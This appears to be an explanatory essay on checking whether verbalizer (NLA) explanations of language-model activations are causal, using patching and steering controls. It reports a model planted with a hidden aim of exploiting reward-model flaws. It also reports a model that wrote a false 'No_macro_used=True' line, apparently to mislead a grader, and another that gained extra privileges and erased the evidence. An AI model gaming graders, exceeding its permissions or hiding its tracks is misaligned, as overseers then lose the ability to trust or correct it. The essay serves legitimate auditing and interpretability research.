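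Bai treats a higher rate as better performance. However, every prompt came from a benchmark, so a method that always answered "this is an evaluation" would have scored 100%. Without ordinary conversations for comparison, the rates don't show which method was most accurate. The methods may also have been measuring different things. A direct question introduces the idea of a test, while the NLA describes an activation from before anyone mentioned one. Bai also suggests that the model's small size may explain why the NLA found less awareness than in Opus.

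One of the oracle's answers was subtly misleading. It rated an evaluation as likely because of the "structured format and specific layer mention", but Bai traced both features to the placeholder tokens that mark where activations go in the oracle's own prompt. The answer therefore partly described the oracle's input, not the target's. This happened with an oracle that Bai had trained on a narrower set of tasks, not with the released oracles.

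The methods also disagreed when Bai used them to predict stories the model had not yet written. A judge model extracted predictions that went beyond the prompt from the NLA's explanations of prompts such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper". About 61% of these predictions matched the story. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how many a reader could have guessed from the prompt, since a story about a lighthouse is likely to include a storm. When Bai turned the NLA's predictions into questions, the trained self-report method answered 47.7% correctly and the trained oracle 27.3%. The NLA's explanations addressed fewer than 5% of the questions Bai had written for the other two methods.

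Agreement between independent methods would help corroborate a claim that a model suspected a test. Bai's results suggest that the methods often won't agree, but they don't show why. The methods may detect different parts of one computation or different mechanisms behind the same behavior, or some of their reports may have little connection to any mechanism.

### A hidden aim that researchers planted

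Hidden aims are easier to study when researchers create them. Anthropic had earlier trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted this auditing game to NLAs, with an AI agent as the auditor.

The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the models that scored its responses. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and use whichever tools the researchers assigned. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew these flaws had been documented.

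Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs also raised the win rate when auditors could search all the training data. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, NLAs gave no benefit and were close to a distraction, because searching for "reward model" led almost immediately to the fictional paper.

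The result without training data is the most relevant to real audits, because a harmful aim might not come from any identifiable set of documents. The auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time, but an auditor can repeat an investigation and follow up on a promising report. However, the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, as they did in the rhyming experiment on Haiku 3.5. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the scoring models.

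The NLA may also have named the fictional paper without reading it from the activation. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the target, so its weights already contained traces of the paper. An auditor would still learn about the target's aim, because those traces came from the target. But if the verbalizer mentions the paper because of its own training, the mention is not evidence of what the target was doing when it produced a particular output.

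Finding the aim also differs from explaining an output because the aim underlies dozens of behaviors. In a typical successful investigation, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA labelled this as one of the "known reward model biases". If a user then asked the same model for a chocolate cake recipe, the NLA might give the same explanation. The model would still have the aim, but the recipe would contain chocolate even without the aim, so the auditor would be wrong to cite it as the cause. Mentions of the aim also appeared on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", which suggests that NLA explanations can mention the aim whether or not it is affecting the current answer.

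### What system cards claim

System cards describe using these tools on models in which nobody has planted a known aim. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented" with activation oracles and other methods, but individual findings are often worded less tentatively.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes this episode, as do Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who write that the NLA explanations "suggest" the model was reasoning about a grader and viewed the line as a trick to mislead the grader. Anthropic's public announcement says that NLAs "revealed" that Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us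 About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think tank's reading of the card, states as fact that in one training episode the model "reasoned internally" about how to avoid detection by a grader. These accounts may not all concern the same episode, but they show how an explanation's content can end up reported as what a model thought.

Bazzani and Mossing describe another case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview exploited a system to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. They write that the NLA's text "characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection", which leaves open whether the text was right.

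In the macro example, the script shows that the line is false. According to the explanation, the model wrote it to mislead a grader. If so, the model would have left the line out had it not expected a grader, whereas a careless repetition of the instruction would have appeared anyway. The claim that a model viewed a permissions bypass as legitimate likewise implies that it would otherwise have refrained. An NLA explanation alone is weak support for either counterfactual, since NLAs did not improve predictions about prompt edits in the CHIVE test. Editing "reward" to "penalty" did change Opus's choice of numbers, so information about grading can affect an output, but showing this required an intervention.

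References to graders are also hard to interpret because something scores every response in reinforcement learning, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. "The model is considering how a grader will judge this" may therefore fit many training episodes, including those where the model would have written the same thing without a grader. The newsletter *41 days* reports that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 found unspoken reasoning about graders in about 5% of training episodes. Even if all these detections were correct, the figure would not measure how often the reasoning changed what the model did.

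Auditors give more weight to claims that recur. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Mythos Preview card, notes that the verbalizer may confabulate but counts consistent mentions of a concept across tokens as solid evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this practice when they applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of a text, because claims that appeared in several explanations were more likely to be true. But they checked only claims about the text. Neighbouring activations have much in common, and the same verbalizer reads all of them, so it could repeat one misinterpretation at every token. A generic explanation such as "The model is taking a test" could also recur at every token of an exam question.

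A test by Bazzani and Mossing comes closer to the kind of claim auditors make. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. A judge then searched the NLA explanations for signs that Qwen knew the result was untrue, such as the phrase "mock license records". The researchers know that the model made up the records, so they can check that part of the explanation, but not whether "mock" reflects an intention to deceive or just the look of placeholder data. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

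Šekrst and Geld propose that audit reports list what an explanation identifies separately from its account of what the state does, and mark that account as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. For the macro example, the report would state that the explanations referred to a grader and list the attempt to mislead the grader as untested. They also warn that a regulator might treat the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence. That would be a mistake, because the NLA's explanations in the blackmail test omitted suspicions that Opus had put in writing.

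## Which experiment would separate a causal explanation from a generic one?

To test an explanation such as "the model was trying to mislead a grader", an experiment could edit the prompt, move the resulting state back into the original run, and then try the same change on cases where a generic explanation and a specific one imply different results. This would be better than CHIVE's prompt edits, which don't locate the state that carries an effect, or steering with an edited NLA explanation, which doesn't show what the state was doing before steering.

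### Swapping a state between two runs

The central operation is the interchange intervention, in which the researcher works out what the output should become before patching.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in a certain unit. Given 1, 3 and 5, the unit should hold 4, and the network outputs 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, the unit should hold 9, and the network outputs 15. If we copy the unit's value from the second run into the first, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14, which neither run produced. If the unit stored something else, the output would probably not be 14.

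If every such swap produces the output the hypothesis implies, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning its steps have the same effects as the parts of the network they summarize. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the implied output. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly on this measure if it reaches its answers in a different way than the hypothesis describes.

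Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a swap is a difference between two rates:

effect = P(output | patched) − P(output | unpatched)

Both probabilities are for the same prompt and the same kind of output, such as a refusal. An effect of 0 means the swap did not change the probability, and an effect of −1 means an output that always occurred without the swap never occurs with it.

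### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the Dallas experiment, swapping Texas for California changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The experiment shows what a specific explanation has to achieve. Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out which, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the answer with a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates part of Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They sorted its components into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and fixed the groups before measuring the effect of any intervention.

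They then suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led Haiku to write something other than a capital. For the swap, they took the California components from a second prompt that replaced Dallas with Oakland.

"The model is about to name a capital" is therefore a causal explanation, since suppressing the internal state it describes stops the model from naming one. But it fits every question about a capital and doesn't imply which city the model will name. "The model has worked out that the state is Texas" implies Austin, and swapping Texas for California made the model say "Sacramento". Damaging the model could have stopped it from saying "Austin", but would have been very unlikely to make it say "Sacramento".

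Even in this case, the route through Texas is only part of the cause, because Lindsey and colleagues found that it coexists with a shortcut. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state. Šekrst and Geld add that the components belong to the replacement model, although the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku.

The result also depends on where the researcher intervenes. *MicroLens* (2026) repeated the swap in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, with 25 questions about US cities. Swapping the state at the city's token produced the new state's capital only up to about layer 25 of 34, because by then the last token had already copied the state. A swap at another point made Gemma answer with a state instead of a capital. A researcher who tried only a late layer at the city's token could have rejected a correct explanation.

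### One refusal, worked through

In the earlier imagined example, a user asks how to kill a frozen Python process, and the model refuses. A verbalizer reads the activation on the prompt's last token and outputs, "The model takes 'kill' for violence." The counts in this example are invented.

The researcher first breaks the explanation into causal steps that an experiment could disprove. For example, the explanation might be that the word "kill" leads the model to represent the request as violent, and that this representation leads it to refuse. If so, the model should usually answer when "stop" replaces "kill", and also when "kill" stays in the prompt but the researcher patches in the internal state from the "stop" run. If an explanation implies no result of this kind, the experiment cannot test it.

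A generic rival explanation, "The model is in its refusal state," fits the output equally well. It mentions nothing in the request, so it gives no reason to expect the "stop" edit to matter more than any other small edit. Both explanations lead us to expect a refusal if "Ruby" replaces "Python", but they differ over the "stop" edit, so that edit is the useful one for telling them apart.

Before looking at any results, the researcher chooses the edits, the layer and token, and the rule for counting a refusal. The model then gives 30 responses in each condition:

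| Condition | Refusals (invented) | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 28 of 30 | |
| "stop" replaces "kill" | 5 of 30 | −0.77 |
| "Ruby" replaces "Python" | 27 of 30 | −0.03 |
| Original request, with the state from the "stop" run | 9 of 30 | −0.63 |

The "stop" edit shows that the refusal depended on the word "kill", and the "Ruby" edit shows that not every change of wording ends the refusal. Neither result involves the activation that the verbalizer read.

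The patch separates a causal explanation from a generic one. It reduced refusals from 28 of 30 to 9 of 30, a change of −0.63 in the refusal rate, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.82 to −0.45. The prompt edit removed 23 refusals and the patch removed 19, so the single patched state accounts for about 83% of the edit's effect. The rest may reach the output through other tokens or layers.

Real patches often recover much less. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched tokens that an attribution method had picked out as important. Patching one group of tokens recovered about 11% of the effect of changing the prompt in each of two models. Patching two groups together recovered 16% in one model and 19% in the other.

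### What else did the patch change?

Copying a whole activation copies everything that differs between the two runs. The "stop" run differs from the original in both wording and how violent the request seems, so a successful patch alone does not show that the apparent violence mattered.

One test is to patch in a state from a run with different wording but the same supposed meaning. If the user asks how to "murder" a frozen process and the model again refuses, patching in the state from that run should preserve the original refusal. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used a control like this on a model that followed chains of ten facts. Patching in a state from a run that had reached the same intermediate entity by another route preserved the original answer in more than 98% of cases. States from runs that had reached a different entity could change the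 answer.

The researcher should also patch from the "Ruby" run to measure the effect of inserting any slightly different state. If 27 of 30 responses are still refusals, the control's effect is −0.03, and the part of the main effect that depends on replacing "kill" is −0.63 − (−0.03), or −0.60. A random vector with the same length as the difference between the "kill" and "stop" states provides another control.

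Repeating an intervention at other tokens and layers shows whether the location matters. In the experiment on the couplet about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the components for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" at different tokens. The intervention affected the final word only when they applied it at the line break. This result fits an explanation about a plan at the line break better than one about a general preference for certain words.

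*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) pairs each patch with one at a random position and adds a positive control, a patch that should have an effect if the method works. The model in that study looks up facts given in its prompt, so the positive control replaces the activations of the fact itself. If the positive control has no effect, a failed patch elsewhere is weak evidence about the explanation.

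### Trying the patch on unrelated refusals

The researcher still has to determine whether the patch acts on a state representing violence or on a general refusal state. To do this, the researcher applies it to requests that the model refuses for other reasons, such as a request to help forge a prescription. Copying the whole state from the Python conversation would erase much of what the model represents about the prescription, so it is better to add only the difference between the "stop" and "kill" states, after checking that doing so also ends the original refusal.

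Suppose the model refuses the prescription request in 29 of 30 responses without the added difference and in 28 of 30 with it. This supports the specific explanation, because the change ended the refusal of the other request but barely affected this one. If the model instead refuses in only 8 of 30 responses with the added difference, the change has probably weakened a refusal state that both requests share.

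In that case, the prompt edit still shows that "kill" triggered the refusal of the Python request, because that evidence doesn't depend on any activation. But the patch no longer supports the claim that this activation represents violence. "The model is in its refusal state" explains the patching results just as well, so it is the better-supported description of this activation. An auditor could report the word as the trigger and the state as a general cause of refusals, and leave open how the model got from the word to that state.

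The researcher should also choose cases where the specific explanation implies that the change will work. If the model wrongly refuses to say how to "kill the lights" on a stage, the same change should make it answer that question too. If the model then answers about the stage lights but still refuses the prescription question, the result would fit a mistaken reading of "kill", whereas answers to both would fit a general refusal state.

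An explanation may also hold for only some of the cases it seems to cover. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tested whether a model retrieves an item by its position in the text, by swapping states between pairs of prompts from a set of 512 that the model had answered correctly. The hypothesis held perfectly mostly in groups of prompts with the item near the beginning or end. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this, so it is better to report results for each kind of refusal separately.

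### A patch can open a new route

A patch can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described how this can happen when a patch replaces only part of a state. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* to argue that an edit can succeed without identifying the mechanism the model normally uses.

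Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a request seems violent and −1 if it doesn't, but no later part of the model uses it. If the second fell below 0, the model would stop refusing, but it stays at 0 in every ordinary run. The state is therefore (1, 0) for requests that seem violent and (−1, 0) for all others.

Suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction, which combines the two numbers equally. This changes (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second number is now below 0 and the refusal ends, although that number plays no part in ordinary refusals. Copying the whole state would have given (−1, 0) and left the refusal in place, so a whole-state patch is a useful comparison for any partial one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also warns that when researchers train a direction instead of choosing it, the training objective can inflate the measured effect.

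### Steering beyond the normal range

Strong steering can mislead even if the feature follows the right concept. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names an unfamiliar film, song, city or basketball player. Steering with this feature makes the model say that it cannot answer. Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions, where steering raised the share of such responses from 33% to 79%.

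The steering had raised the component's value to about 118, but without steering it stayed below 32. Che and Li therefore took 400 new questions and set the component to 15.5 at a single token, which is high but within the normal range. The model declined 38.5% of the questions, compared with 37.0% without the change, a difference within the noise. Setting the component to the steered value at the same token raised the rate to 49%. The explanation "The model declines because this component marks the name as unfamiliar" would have passed a steering test, but the component barely affected the answer at ordinary values.

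A companion component was more active for familiar names and seemed to represent familiarity, but it failed a similar test. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of an abbreviation, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole state at one token from the common-name question into the abbreviation question recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the component's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the component did not carry the advantage.

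In their main tests, Che and Li set a feature only to values it takes on natural inputs. Installation copies the value from a run that shows the behavior into a matched run that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. They divide each change by the natural difference between the runs, so a score of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole difference. In the invented refusal test, patching the "stop" state into the "kill" request is a removal and scores 19/23, or 0.83. Installation would patch the "kill" state into the "stop" request and check whether refusals rise from 5 towards 28.

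A third test is rescue. The researcher makes a change early in the model that alters both the feature and the behavior, then restores the feature at a later point and measures how much of the behavior returns. Here are some of the results:

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of features for singular and plural subjects, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for known or unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
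| Direction for known or unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Single component for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |

Only the grammatical features did well on all three tests. Installing the Llama direction was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma, the reverse was true. A researcher who ran only one of these two tests would therefore have believed the explanation for one model and doubted it for the other. For the single component, neither installation nor removal had an effect clearly different from zero.

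How a researcher writes a value into the model can also affect the result. Setting the grammatical features to the same values with a different method lowered the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56. Che and Li therefore treat each result as evidence about a particular intervention, including the tokens it edits and the method it uses.

### Does the effect depend on the feature?

Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?* that a random vector may be too easy a control for testing whether models draw on the cause of an answer when they explain it. The models saw multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When explaining the answer, the models attributed it to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4%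 of cases.

Eftekharizadeh studied models' own explanations rather than a verbalizer's, but the same controls apply. One test copied states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the measured output by 0.194, while copying states from a run where the expert had named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. Almost all the effect came from inserting a state from another run, whichever option the expert had named, so the 0.194 shift is little evidence that the explanation draws on the expert's choice.

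Another test used a direction that predicted which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fitted the activations for new questions with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Erasing the direction had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the option in the sentence, but in all three repetitions this was clearly larger than the effect of a random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations.

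Eftekharizadeh then built a control direction by the same procedure, but with scrambled labels for which option the expert had named. This control reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A rule fixed in advance required it to reproduce less than half, so the result failed. The result would have passed if it had been compared only with the random direction. A comparable control for the edit from "rewarded" to "penalized" in Claude Opus 4.6 would change an unrelated claim in the same explanation and build a vector from that edit in the same way.

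The experiment should also compare the sizes of the edits. Erasing two directions of the same length can change a state by different amounts, because erasing a direction removes only the state's component along it. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the state's component along the direction met the study's criterion. But this replacement changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random control did, so its larger effect may only reflect a larger edit.

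Results from the same model show why the design should be fixed before collecting the final data. Erasing the direction had a clear effect on the questions used to settle the design, but its effect on new questions was indistinguishable from zero.

### When the patch changes nothing

Suppose the patch in the refusal example leaves 27 of 30 refusals in place, although replacing "kill" with "stop" ends most of them. The explanation may be wrong about the state, or the state may matter but other parts of the model carry the same information.

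A small or null effect from removing a direction at one token can badly understate the direction's role. Che and Li tested a direction for refusing an instruction to answer. Setting it to a natural value at one token raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so the direction could affect the output. Removing it at that token lowered refusals by only 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

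Later components can also make up for a missing one, as some studies have found after disabling parts of a model. Installation or rescue may detect a feature that removal misses, because restoring one of several duplicates can bring the behavior back. If the behavior needs several components together, removing one can end it, while restoring only one does nothing. These possibilities are a reason to run more than one test, and to treat Llama's low removal score in the table above as limited evidence that the direction is unused.

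The experiment also needs enough responses to detect a real effect. With 28 refusals before a patch and 27 after it, the 95% interval for the change in refusal rate runs from about −17 to +11 percentage points, so a true reduction of 10 points could easily go undetected.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test means only that the explanation is "not established" for the route, place and strength that the researcher tried, not that it is false. A null result is more informative if a positive control works at the same place, if patches at other tokens and layers also fail, and if the interval is narrow enough to exclude an effect of the size the explanation implies.

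A failed prompt edit is more direct evidence against a counterfactual claim. If the model refuses just as often after the word is replaced with "stop", the claim that this replacement would prevent the refusal is false, whatever happens inside the model. The original word could still be a cause if the request contains a second trigger that is enough on its own, such as a line about hiding the process from an administrator. Removing each trigger separately and then both together would test for this.

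### What the steps cost

The table shows roughly how much computation the refusal test takes with 30 responses per condition. The figure for the full search is based on a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Writing the prediction and the rival | Some thought, and no runs of the model |
| Original prompt, relevant edit and irrelevant edit | 90 responses, with ordinary access to the model |
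| One patch | Access to activations, a run to record the state, and 30 patched responses |
| Each control for the patch | Another 30 responses |
| Each unrelated refusal | 60 responses, half of them with the added difference |
| Patching every layer and token separately | 640 places, or 19,200 responses |

As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, a single patch takes only two prompts and three passes through the model, but researchers usually search across layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. They can avoid most of the computation by measuring the probability of the next word instead of sampling whole responses. *Whose Effect Is It?* does this for film reviews, measuring how far a patch moves the odds of "terrible" against "great". This shortcut is risky for refusals, because Kazei found that a model can start a response as if refusing and then answer. Researchers do better to use it to find promising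 places to patch, then test those places with full responses to new prompts.

A verbalizer could save some of this work by suggesting where to look. Finding the components in the Dallas case took a replacement model with 30 million of them and a lot of manual sorting, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the sorting. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, its method found the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing the components it found made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Šekrst and Geld expect checking an explanation to take little work once someone has located the state in the model.

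Developers often don't need to know which activation carries the effect. If a developer wants to know why a chatbot refuses questions about Python, the 90 responses to the original and edited prompts are enough to identify "kill" as the trigger. Trying "terminate", "murder" and "kill the lights" can show how far the problem extends, and the developer can test a fix in the same way.

Testing an explanation that makes a claim about the model's internal state, such as that the model suspected a test, requires more than a prompt edit. The researcher would have to patch activations between runs that differ in suspicion but match in format and subject, and check whether the model's behavior changes.
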